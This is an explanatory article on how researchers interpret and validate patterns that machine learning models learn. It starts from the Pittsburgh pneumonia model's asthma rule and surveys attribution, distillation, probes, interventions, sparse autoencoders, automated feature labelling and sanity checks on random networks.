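# Human interpretation and validation of patterns discovered by machine learning models

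## From a pattern in a model to a claim about the world

Machine learning builds computer models by fitting them to examples instead of having a person write out the rules. A fitted model predicts using patterns, which are regularities it has learned from the data. Specialists already know many of these patterns, but some are new to everyone, so scientists, doctors and mathematicians now also use models as a source of ideas. They try to turn a pattern into a finding, which is a claim about the world that would hold whether or not the model existed. To do so, they first have to identify the pattern, often with an interpretability method (a procedure that turns a model's behaviour or internal numbers into something a person can read). Then they have to check that the pattern is real and that they have interpreted it correctly.

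Even people who interpret a pattern correctly can easily make mistakes when validating it. In the 1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one model contained a rule that patients with asthma were at lower risk. The rule was true of the patients in the data, but using it to guide treatment could have killed people.

### How a model learns a pattern nobody asked for

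The Pittsburgh project aimed to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, which costs less and is more comfortable. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of these patients died. Clinical experts picked 46 variables that they thought might be relevant to survival, such as age, temperature, blood tests and whether the patient had asthma.

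One of the eight methods was a neural network, a model made of layers of simple arithmetic units connected by adjustable numbers called weights. This network had about 600 weights. During training, a program fed in a patient's data, compared the network's output with what had happened to that patient (0 for survival, 1 for death), and changed the weights to bring the output closer to that outcome. It went through 9,847 patients 20,000 times, which took about a day on a workstation of the period.

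People chose the network's inputs, the outcome and the general shape of the model, and training set the rest solely to reduce the size of the errors. Nobody specified that fever matters, or whether it raises or lowers risk. A regularity that reduces the errors can come from biology, but it can equally come from doctors' habits or the way a clerk fills in a form, and training does not distinguish between these sources. The result can therefore surprise the people who designed the model. The pneumonia database, for example, recorded both normal and missing heart rates as zero. Two decades later, another group plotted risk against heart rate, saw an odd flat stretch in the curve, and only then noticed that no patient in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

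A network's 600 weights are hard to read. The project also tried a rule learner, a program that searches for statements of the form "if the patient has these characteristics, predict this outcome", and anyone could read the rules it found. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the history of the asthma rule and reports that a newer kind of model found the same pattern again in the old records.

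Someone who comes across such a rule can ask three separate questions: whether the pattern in the data is stronger than chance would explain, whether the model uses it, and what we can conclude from it about the world.

### Is the pattern in the data beyond chance?

A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit any pattern in its training data, including ones that arose by chance. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) gives the extreme case of a look-up table, which reproduces every example it has stored and can predict nothing else. Researchers usually guard against this by setting aside some examples before training and using them only to test the finished model. The Pittsburgh group held out 4,352 patients, about 30% of the total.

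A common score on held-out data is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC). It is the probability that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose a model scores three patients who died at 0.60, 0.30 and 0.15, and three who survived at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives nine pairs. The patients at 0.60 and 0.30 score higher than all three survivors, which makes six correct pairs. The patient at 0.15 scores higher than two of the survivors, which brings the total to eight out of nine, an AUROC of 0.89. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if all six were halved.

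On the held-out pneumonia patients, the 2015 model scored 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up weighted variables. These scores rule out chance as an explanation for the model's overall performance, but they are much weaker evidence for any single pattern in it, because an accurate model can contain wrong patterns. In the 2015 model, for example, the risk of death seemed to drop after the age of 100. Caruana and colleagues doubted the drop because few patients were older than 95, and because the risk curve at those ages varied widely when they retrained the model on 100 random resamples of the data.

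Held-out data also lose their value through data leakage, when information from the test set reaches the training process and the test partly measures memory. Cooper and colleagues disclosed a case in the Pittsburgh study. The builders of the logistic regression had chosen candidate variables by checking each one against survival in all 14,199 patients, including the test patients, and two other models used the resulting list. Cooper and colleagues warned that this could bias the scores of all three. The rule learner and the neural network started from the full set of variables, so this leak did not affect them.

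The rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 model all found the asthma pattern. Their agreement makes it unlikely that the pattern is a quirk of one algorithm, but it could still be an accident of the dataset they share. A stronger check is external validation, which tests a finding on data from other people, places or instruments. Studies of other diseases cannot externally validate a pneumonia model, but they do show that the association appears elsewhere. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, a meta-analysis of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the odds of death with asthma were 0.78 times the odds without it (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 0.88), and 0.73 times among hospital patients alone.

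### Does the model use it?

A pattern can be present in the data and play no part in a given model's predictions. For the 2015 model the matter is simple, because Caruana and colleagues chose a type of model that people can read directly, a generalized additive model with pairwise interactions. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here y is the outcome, E[y] is its expected value (the probability of death, if the outcome is death), and g is a fixed function that converts the probability to a scale on which contributions add. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve for one variable and each fᵢⱼ is a surface for a pair of variables, so readers can plot the curves and draw the surfaces as heat maps. The pneumonia model had 46 curves and 10 surfaces. Its scale is log odds, so a total score s corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and a patient at the baseline of about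 −2.2 has a 10% risk. If the asthma term were −0.3 (an invented figure), it would lower that patient's risk to 7.6%. The asthma term in the real model was negative, and the model used this pattern by adding the term to the score of every patient with asthma.

Nobody checked whether the neural network had learned the pattern. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had found it, the more accurate network must have found it too. That is a good guess, but it is based on the behaviour of a different model.

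An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computes, and plausible if it seems sensible to a person, whether or not it is faithful. If a program had written a short account of the network's reasoning that listed asthma among the dangers, a doctor would have accepted it, since asthma is a lung disease, but the account would probably have been false. The statement "asthma lowers the score" sounded absurd but was faithful to the 2015 model. Anyone judging the two explanations by whether they made sense would have picked the wrong one. The asthma rule was discovered because it was both faithful and implausible, and people investigate what seems implausible. A misleading pattern that agreed with what doctors already believed would have been more likely to go unnoticed.

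### What does it say about the world?

Caruana and colleagues explain that doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others with pneumonia. The models learned the rule from data that recorded the patients' asthma and survival. But the project's goal was to use the predictions to decide whom to admit. A doctor who followed them would have sent people with asthma home, without the care that had produced their good results.

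The project's own researchers had recognized the general problem before the asthma story appeared in print. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues pointed out that every patient in the database had been in hospital. Any model of these data therefore predicts the risk of dying in hospital, and using it to decide whom to send home assumes that patients who do well in hospital would do no worse at home. Held-out scores could not test this assumption, because the test patients had all received hospital care too. One of the rule sets put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in its low-risk group, and 15 of those died, which met the clinicians' target of about 1%. Deleting the asthma pattern from a model would, if anything, make such scores slightly worse, because the pattern also held among the test patients.

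Caruana and colleagues' explanation is also a claim about the world, and they state it without testing it. They don't report how many of the asthma patients went to intensive care or how the others fared. In later slides, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana adds a second cause, which is that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. Data on another disease suggest that intensive care may not be the full explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* followed people who were all already critically ill with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. This is weak evidence, because the comparison doesn't adjust for age or other illnesses and only 125 patients had stable asthma, but it does make the familiar explanation look less settled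 than its frequent retelling suggests.

In the asthma case, intensive care is a step between asthma and survival, so the case isn't quite confounding, although writers often classify it that way. Doctors gave intensive care because of the asthma, and in that sense asthma did lead to lower mortality. A confounder is a third factor that produces a link between two things when neither causes the other. For example, pneumonia patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney test, had a lower risk of death. Doctors probably did not order the test for people who looked well, and those people tended to live, so the confounder is how ill the patient looked. In both cases, the link breaks when someone changes the decisions that created it.

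The asthma rule was also a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts well in the data at hand but fails on data gathered differently. It would still have passed a test in another country's hospitals if doctors there also rushed asthma patients into intensive care. External validation catches a shortcut only if the new data differ in the relevant way, which here is how patients were treated. Ambrosino and colleagues planned such a check, using a study that included patients treated at home, but doctors would still have decided who went home. The cleanest test would be to randomly assign people with asthma and pneumonia to hospital or home, which would be unethical.

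The pattern was real, and at least one model was shown to use it, but it still misled anyone who read it as advice. Whether it counts as an error depends on how the model is used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) calls the unedited model a good one for health insurers, who want to know what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive. The same model needs repair before a doctor uses it to choose that care.

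The asthma pattern is easy to repair once someone knows about it. In a readable model, a person can delete the asthma term or reverse its sign. The Pittsburgh team could also have repaired the neural network, for instance by leaving out the asthma variable, but they rejected it because it might have learned other such patterns that they had not found. They used logistic regression instead. Their caution looks justified, because the 2015 model contained two more suspicious terms that the original project had missed, which linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk.

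### Interpretability and explainability

In a June 2026 review, the physicists Gambhir and colleagues proposed separating interpretability from explainability, which many authors treat as synonyms. They define interpretability as whether a person can understand, or at least approximate, how a model gets from input to output, and explainability as whether a person can connect what they have read out of the model to existing knowledge of the field. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, because its form stays the same. Whether that value agrees with anything else known about the universe is a matter of explainability. On this account, a model has to be interpretable to some degree before anyone can explain it, and interpretable models without an explanation are common.

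The asthma term fits the scheme well. It was interpretable once someone saw the minus sign, and it became explainable when someone who knew hospitals mentioned intensive care. A weakness of the scheme is that its definition of explainability doesn't require anyone to test this kind of link to existing knowledge, which can be wrong or only partly right.

Gambhir and colleagues call it an open question whether these are good definitions, and other authors use the terms differently. Mengaldo (2024), in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science*, uses "interpretability" to mean finding out what data a model relied on. The paper leaves the question of why to human experts, warning that the pattern may be a spurious correlation that leads them to pursue a wrong answer. *Beyond Explainability*, an American Physical Society abstract for a conference talk, uses "explainability" to mean accounting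 for a model's behaviour after training, which Gambhir and colleagues would mostly call interpretability. Caruana and colleagues avoid both words in their title and write "intelligible".

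## How interpretability methods read a pattern out of a model

Anyone could read the asthma term in the 2015 pneumonia model, but many models now used in science are large neural networks, and a person can learn almost nothing by looking at their weights. Finding a pattern in such a network requires an interpretability method, and there are five common families. Attribution and distillation treat the network as a function and study how its output depends on its input. Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders work on the network's activations, which are the numbers its internal units compute for a particular input.

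### Attribution

An attribution method scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to the model's output. People usually read the scores as a heat map over an image or as colours on the words of a sentence.

The simplest score is the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) shows how it fails with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

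Their own method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline, which is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here F is the model, x the input, x′ the baseline, and α a number that runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Take f = x₁·x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The point on the line at α is (2α, 3α). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, which equals 3α and averages 1.5 along the line. Multiplying this average by 2 gives x₁ a score of 3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which equals 2α and averages 1. Multiplying this average by 3 gives x₂ a score of 3. The scores total 6, the difference between f(2, 3) and f(0, 0). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that integrated gradients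 always has it. Multiplying each input by its gradient only at (2, 3) would give each a score of 6, for a total of 12.

In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line. Completeness provides a check on the approximation, because if the scores don't add up to the right total, the sum needs more points.

The scores still depend on the baseline. With a baseline of (1, 1), the same input gives x₁ a score of 2 and x₂ a score of 3. The scores also don't show how the model combines its inputs. With the original baseline, the function 1.5x₁ + x₂ would produce the same scores of 3 and 3, although it doesn't multiply the inputs together.

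Other attribution methods make other choices, and their results often disagree. For the smaller of two inputs, min(x₁, x₂), at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while Shapley–Shubik, a method from economics, splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude from a survey of the field that every such method rests on assumptions of this kind. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Methods disagree partly because they remove features in different ways. One method might replace a patient's age with the ages of random other patients, while another uses only ages typical of people with the same illnesses. The two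 approaches agree only if age is unrelated to the other variables.

Attribution gives evidence about whether a model uses an input for a given prediction, relative to a stated baseline, but it can't establish whether the pattern the model learned is sound. Sundararajan and colleagues applied their method to a model that sorts questions by the type of answer they need. The words "total number" had high scores for numeric questions, which is a sensible rule. The name "charles" had a high score for yes/no questions, which is almost certainly an accident of the training data. The scores don't distinguish the sensible rule from the accident. People can do so only because they already know English, and a biologist has no comparable knowledge of an unfamiliar gene.

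### Distillation

In distillation, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records its outputs, and fits a short formula or a simple model to them. One way to find a formula is symbolic regression, in which a program builds candidates from variables, constants and operations such as addition and multiplication. The program scores each candidate on its errors and length, keeps the best ones, and alters them to produce the next round.

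If a network had learned to multiply two numbers, symbolic regression could return the formula x₁·x₂, which makes the multiplication explicit in a way that attribution scores do not. A simpler variant fits a linear model to the network's behaviour near one input. Near (2, 3) that model would be 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 6, which gives the correct 6 at (2, 3) but 16 at (4, 5), where the network's output is 20. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the function may be flat throughout the sampled neighbourhood, so the local model can miss an input that matters. The method also needs a very large number of samples for images.

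Several formulas can fit the samples equally well when the inputs vary too little. If x₁ was 2 in every sample, for example, then 2x₂, x₁·x₂ and ½x₁²·x₂ give identical values, and a preference for short formulas would select 2x₂. The formula is not identifiable in this case, meaning that the available observations don't single out one explanation. The researcher can easily run the network with other values of x₁. But if x₁ never varied in the training data either, the network's outputs at those values are extrapolations, and a formula fitted to them describes how the network extrapolates.

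A formula that matches the network on new inputs is good evidence about which function the network computes, although the network may compute it by quite different steps. A formula also helps specialists find out whether the pattern holds in the world, because they can compare it with existing theory and derive new predictions, which they must then test by making the measurements.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether some piece of information can be read from a model's activations. The researcher needs examples with labels, runs the model on them, and saves the activations from one layer. A typical probe then learns a list of weights w and a constant b so that

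p = σ(w·a + b)

gives the probability of the label, where a is the list of activations and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an accuracy score on held-out examples, plus w itself, which is a direction in the space of activations.

Jedryszek, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1's trunk-diffusion boundary*, trained probes on Boltz-1, an open model that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, called residues. The model's trunk processes the sequence, and its diffusion module then generates the positions of the atoms. Stretches of a protein wind into helices, extend into flat strands, or form irregular loops called coil. Probes on the trunk identified helix, strand and coil with F1 scores between 0.79 and 0.90, where 1 is perfect. The F1 score combines precision (the share of residues flagged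 as having a structure that do have it) with recall (the share of residues with that structure that the probe flags).

A low probe score is harder to interpret than a high one. Probes for signal peptides, short tags that direct a protein to its destination, scored 0.76 in the trunk and 0.35 in the diffusion module. Jedryszek and colleagues point out that the drop shows only that a simple probe can no longer read the information, and that the module may hold it in another form or still receive it from the trunk.

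Incomplete labels can also lower a probe's score. The helix probe scored 0.85 against labels that a program had computed for every residue, but 0.41 against SwissProt, a curated database that leaves most residues unlabelled. About 90% of the apparent false alarms were helices missing from SwissProt. A probe would also be marked wrong for detecting a real pattern that nobody has recorded yet.

Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. For example, a network's first layer might copy two inputs, x₁ and x₂, while its output is just x₁. A probe on the first layer could read x₂ without error, yet changing x₂ would never change the output. To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes.

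### Interventions

In an intervention, researchers remove, add or alter something inside the model while it runs and measure how the output changes. They compare this change with the effect of a random edit of the same size, because a large enough edit will usually change the output.

Jedryszek and colleagues fitted probe directions for helix, strand and coil on 389 proteins and added them to the trunk's final activations for 97 others. The helix direction raised the share of residues in helices by 3.9 percentage points more than a random direction did, and the coil direction raised the share of coil by 6.1 points. As a probe on the same 97 proteins, the strand direction had an F1 score of 0.78, and 93% of the residues it flagged were strands, but adding it changed the share of strand by −0.1 points and turned some helix into coil. At the same dose, the strand direction added at most 0.3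 points of strand at any of the 13 trunk layers the team tried.

Boltz-1 may still use information about strands. The trunk keeps one set of activations for single residues and another for pairs of residues, and Jedryszek and colleagues edited only the single-residue activations. They hypothesize that the information about strands is in the pair activations, because strands form by pairing with each other. Within the main part of the trunk, edits to the single-residue activations can't affect the pair activations. The hypothesis is consistent with earlier work in which another group produced paired strands in Boltz-1 by editing the pair activations.

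When the team removed the helix or coil direction by giving every residue the same value along it, the amount of helix or coil changed by at most 0.4 points. The model may hold the same information in several places. After a similar but more thorough removal, a probe that could also use squares and products of activations still recovered the labels. It therefore remains unclear whether Boltz-1 needs this information.

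Interventions give the most direct evidence on whether a model uses a pattern. A positive result is more informative than a negative one, but both apply only where the researchers edited the model. Interventions also give evidence only about the model, since making Boltz-1 predict more helix doesn't change the actual protein.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who train a probe have to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers hoping for new findings have adopted it. It represents a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Single units in a network make poor features because most respond to several unrelated things.

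In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI use this form:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_pre))

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

Here x is the list of activations for one input. The encoder subtracts a learned offset b_pre and multiplies the result by a matrix W_enc, which produces one value per feature. TopK keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has its own direction in the decoder matrix W_dec. The decoder multiplies the direction of each feature TopK kept by that feature's value, then adds these together. The output x̂ is a reconstruction of x, and training adjusts the matrices and the offset to minimize the squared difference between x and x̂.

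Suppose x is (3, 4), the offset is zero, and there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). If the encoder measures how far x extends along each direction, the values are 3, 4 and 5. With k = 1, the encoder keeps only the third value, and the decoder reconstructs x perfectly as 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4). Without the third feature, the encoder would keep the second value, the decoder would return (0, 4), and the loss would be 9. Since only a few features can be active at once, training favours directions that capture combinations the model often produces.

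Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on the language model GPT-4. When they replaced GPT-4's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with about 10% as much computing power. People who read only the features therefore miss part of what the model uses. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the damage to predictions with the damage from setting the activations to zero. Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee meaningful features. An autoencoder with unlimited features, only one of them active at a time, could store every list of activations as its own feature.

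A feature starts out as an unnamed number in a list. To name it, a researcher runs many inputs through the model, sorts them by how strongly they activate the feature, and looks for what the top ones have in common. It's easy to choose a name that is too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature from earlier work that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" fits all of these examples, but it also fits countless sentences in which the feature is inactive. Looking at more top examples would not expose the error, so someone has to check whether the feature activates on other sentences that fit the label.

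In biology, the inputs can be unreadable to people. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, studied models whose input is the activity of thousands of genes in one cell. For each cell that activated a feature strongly, they found the most similar cells that didn't activate it, replaced the first cell's gene values with theirs one gene at a time, and recorded how much the feature's activation fell. This applies attribution to a feature instead of the model's output. An immunologist then looked at the most important genes for 20 features and 20 ordinary units from each of two models, without knowing which were which. The features were easier to interpret, and some had clear labels such as "cytotoxic lymphocyte", a type of immune cell. But for nearly half of the features, neither the immunologist nor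 an automatic comparison with known gene pathways produced an interpretation. Claye and colleagues suggest that gaps in current biology may explain some of these, but at this stage no one can tell a feature that reflects unknown biology from one that reflects nothing.

When labels exist, a probe usually works better than a sparse autoencoder. In Boltz-1, the best single autoencoder feature for strand scored 0.51, against 0.82 for a probe. A sparse autoencoder mainly supplies candidate features. Researchers need an intervention to find out whether the model uses a candidate, and outside data to find out whether it corresponds to anything in the world.

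### Naming features with language models

Nobody can name 16 million features by hand, so researchers have language models do it. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) built a widely used pipeline for this in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first run 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model and record where each feature is active. They then give a language model 40 short passages that activate a feature, with the active words marked, and ask for a brief description. Finally, they give a language model the description and some new passages and ask it to pick out the ones that activate the feature, which is easier when the description is good.

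Writing descriptions this way would cost about $200 per million features, but checking them can cost much more. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) used the pipeline on 540 features for about $50, of which $45 was spent on scoring the descriptions.

Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the passages that activated a feature most strongly were concise but often missed the weaker examples, while descriptions written from the full range could become too vague to be useful. Some features are hard to describe from their inputs. One had no simple pattern in the text that activated it, but turning it up made the model produce words about reputation. For such features, the pipeline includes an intervention-based score, which measures how well the description fits the text the model writes when someone turns the feature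 up.

Free-form descriptions can also be vague, and they can describe two similar features in quite different words. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with a structured language for describing features. Its labels were as accurate as ordinary sentences but shorter and more consistent. In user studies, they helped people form correct expectations of what a feature responds to.

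All these scores use a language model to measure whether a description predicts when a feature is active. A person can easily look over the results for English text, but few people can do so for proteins, where the language model's own tendencies become a serious problem.

### Checking labels in a protein model

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, August 2026) separates three tasks that the usual pipeline mixes: choosing which features to examine, testing whether a feature's examples share a pattern, and testing whether its label is true.

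To choose features, the researchers compared sparse autoencoders that each had 2,048 features and differed only in their seed, the random starting point of training. They scored each feature's stability from 0 to 1 by how closely its direction matched its counterparts in two other runs, reasoning that a feature that keeps reappearing is less likely to be an accident.

The next step was an intruder test, in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 received five short stretches of protein with certain residues marked. The feature was active in four of them, and Claude had to pick the one where it was not. A feature passed if Claude was right at least half the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

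Seventeen of 141 features passed, or one for every 8.3 tested. Nine of the features with a stability of at least 0.5 passed, or one for every 1.9 tested. Selecting by stability therefore took about 4.4 times fewer evaluations per interpretable feature (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 8.5), but it missed eight of the 17. The researchers disclose that they chose this group of rarely active features after an earlier comparison found no benefit from stability. The saving in money was also small, because testing all 141 features cost less than $29, and training the two extra autoencoders probably cost more.

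A simpler signal did at least as well. For each feature, Jedryszek and Crook calculated the share of activating residues that were the feature's most common amino acid. This share was at least half for 25 features, including 14 of the 17 that passed, or one passing feature for every 1.8 tested. Calculating it requires only one autoencoder. They thought of using this signal after noticing the relationship in the same 141 features, so it still needs a test on new ones.

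The language model succeeded at the intruder test mostly by comparing amino acids. A simple rule that considered only which amino acids were marked succeeded in 36.3% of trials, compared with 34.3% for the language model. In trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other four stretches, the language model's success rate fell to 15.3%, no better than guessing. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects a protein's structure or function, particularly since autoencoders find many features for single amino acids even in a protein model with shuffled weights.

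The third task gave stronger evidence. Jedryszek and Crook derived a testable prediction from each label. For example, if a feature responds to residues that bind zinc, it should be active unusually often at sites that SwissProt lists as zinc-binding. All 17 labels named the right amino acids, but the language model that wrote them had those amino acids marked in its input. Sixteen labels also named a checkable context, such as a zinc site or the end of a helix, and the checks supported 11 of these.

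The comparison group made a large difference. One feature was labeled as marking a histidine (an amino acid) in the HRD motif, a short sequence found in enzymes called kinases. The feature was active on these histidines 114 times as often as on histidines in general. The ratio would have been 4,516 if the comparison had been with all amino acids, but most of that would only reflect the feature's response to histidine. Four of the five features that marked functional sites, this one and three zinc features, had low stability, so selecting by stability would have excluded them.

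In the study's pilot, almost every feature scored close to chance. The researchers were suspicious, so they tested 20 features that they knew responded to single amino acids. The language model succeeded in only 17% of those trials because its answers were limited to 16 tokens. With a limit of 512 tokens, it succeeded in 97%. Without this check, the researchers could have concluded that the autoencoder had found nothing.

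Biologists already knew the motifs, no human judges took part, and the study did not test whether Boltz-1 uses any of these features. It does show how to turn a label into a claim that data can contradict, a step most automated naming methods omit.

### Searching images for features nobody labelled

In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2025), Beattie, Stevens and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to photographs, where people can see what a feature responds to. They wanted to know whether the method could find traits that nobody had told it to look for. Since no one can check whether an unknown trait is correct, they tested whether the method could rediscover known traits without access to their labels.

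The study used DINOv3, an image model that learns without labels, and split each image into small patches. In the first test, it trained autoencoders on general photographs and compared their features with ADE20K, a collection of images in which people have outlined objects such as beds and roads. For each type of object, the best-matching feature was scored by average precision, which is close to 1 when the patches that activate the feature most are the ones showing that object. The mean was 0.09 for principal component analysis, a standard way of summarizing data, 0.22 for a basic autoencoder, and 0.39 for a better autoencoder design. The better design scored only 0.11 on a different image model, so the results depend heavily on what the underlying model has learned.

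The second test used 56,300 photographs of fish for training and a separate set with ten labelled body parts for checking. Seven of the ten parts had a feature with an average precision of at least 0.3. Features matched common parts such as the head better than parts that take up few patches, which is a drawback when the goal is to discover something rare.

The third test was closest to real research. Some subspecies of two *Heliconius* butterfly species mimic each other and look almost identical, but biologists have worked out small differences in their wings. Beattie and colleagues trained autoencoders on 24,800 butterfly images and ranked the features by how well they separated the two members of a mimic pair, using

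selectivity = 2 × |AUROC − 0.5|

where the AUROC takes the feature's activation as the score and one of the two subspecies as the positive cases. An AUROC of 0.89 would give a selectivity of 0.78. This ranking needs the names of the subspecies but no description of their traits. A co-author who specializes in these butterflies then examined the top five features for each of three pairs. The top feature matched a known trait in every pair, such as the fringe of the hindwing or the position of a red patch on the forewing, and between 60% and 100% of the top five did. One highly ranked image turned out to be a butterfly with the wrong species label.

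This is a promising way to narrow thousands of features to a handful that an expert can examine. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from three pairs and one expert, a member of the team, with no comparison of how often lower-ranked features also match known traits. Beattie and colleagues claim no new biological finding. If the method found a new trait, it would be among the top features that the expert could not match to anything known, but so would differences in how people photographed the specimens and features that separated the subspecies by chance.

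## Testing interpretability methods where the right answer is known

The butterfly study checked a method against traits that biologists had already described. Researchers can run stricter tests by using a model for which they already know the right answer. The simplest such model is an untrained network. Its weights are random, so it has learned no patterns, and an interpretability method that reports a learned pattern in it is wrong. Other tests use artificial data, or trained models of subjects that science already understands, such as the motion of planets.

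### Saliency maps of untrained networks

A saliency map shows an attribution as a heat map over an image. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the maps a method produced for a trained network with those it produced for the same network with random weights. They randomised the whole network at once, layer by layer cumulatively, or one layer at a time while the others kept their learned weights.

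They illustrate the logic with the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose gradient is (w₁, w₂). If training had set the weights to 3 and 0.1, and randomising changed them to 0.4 and 2 (invented figures), the larger component of the gradient would switch from x₁ to x₂. Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a method whose maps stay the same when the weights change can't be describing what the network learned. A second test trains another network on shuffled labels, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "teapot". The maps for this network should also differ from those for the network trained on the correct labels.

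Some popular methods failed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, reports that guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that depended on neither the weights nor the training data, although the methods did well on other measures of quality. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on its way back through the layers, and Guided Grad-CAM combines it with a coarser map. These maps tend to trace the outlines of objects. A program that only detects edges would also draw the outline of a bird, even though that outline looks like a good explanation for the answer "bird".

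*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome of the 2018 test depends on the images and the task. If a picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so similar maps are weak evidence about the method. The paper's experiments therefore used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, with one network trained to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed this version. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps looked different from those of a random network. A method that fails the 2018 test may therefore be unreliable on one kind of data but still useful on others.

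### Sparse autoencoders on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on several versions of each model in Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version was the ordinary trained model, and another was the model before its first training step. In two more versions, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, but in one of these they kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. In a control, they gave each token fresh random numbers every time it appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

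They then used a version of Paulo and colleagues' pipeline to describe 100 features from each autoencoder and score the descriptions. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. For the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one.

A likely reason is that a random network still gives the word "Tuesday" the same numbers every time and keeps it distinguishable from other words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for it. The description "the word Tuesday" is accurate and earns a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about Tuesdays. Heap and colleagues consider that random layers may preserve structure already in the text or may strengthen it. Small simulations gave some support to both possibilities.

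They also found a difference between trained and random models that the usual scores miss. For each feature, they measured how widely its activation was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token i. A feature that responds only to "Tuesday" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose in the later layers, as one would expect if training builds features for ideas that people can express in many words. In the random models, it stayed low. High entropy isn't proof of an abstract feature, however, because the control had high entropy too. Heap and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, and they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained models. They also cite earlier work on chess, where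 autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones.

A good label score on a trained model is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the labelled pattern. Jedryszek and Crook mention features for single amino acids in a protein model with shuffled weights. These are probably another example, since the model takes amino acids as input.

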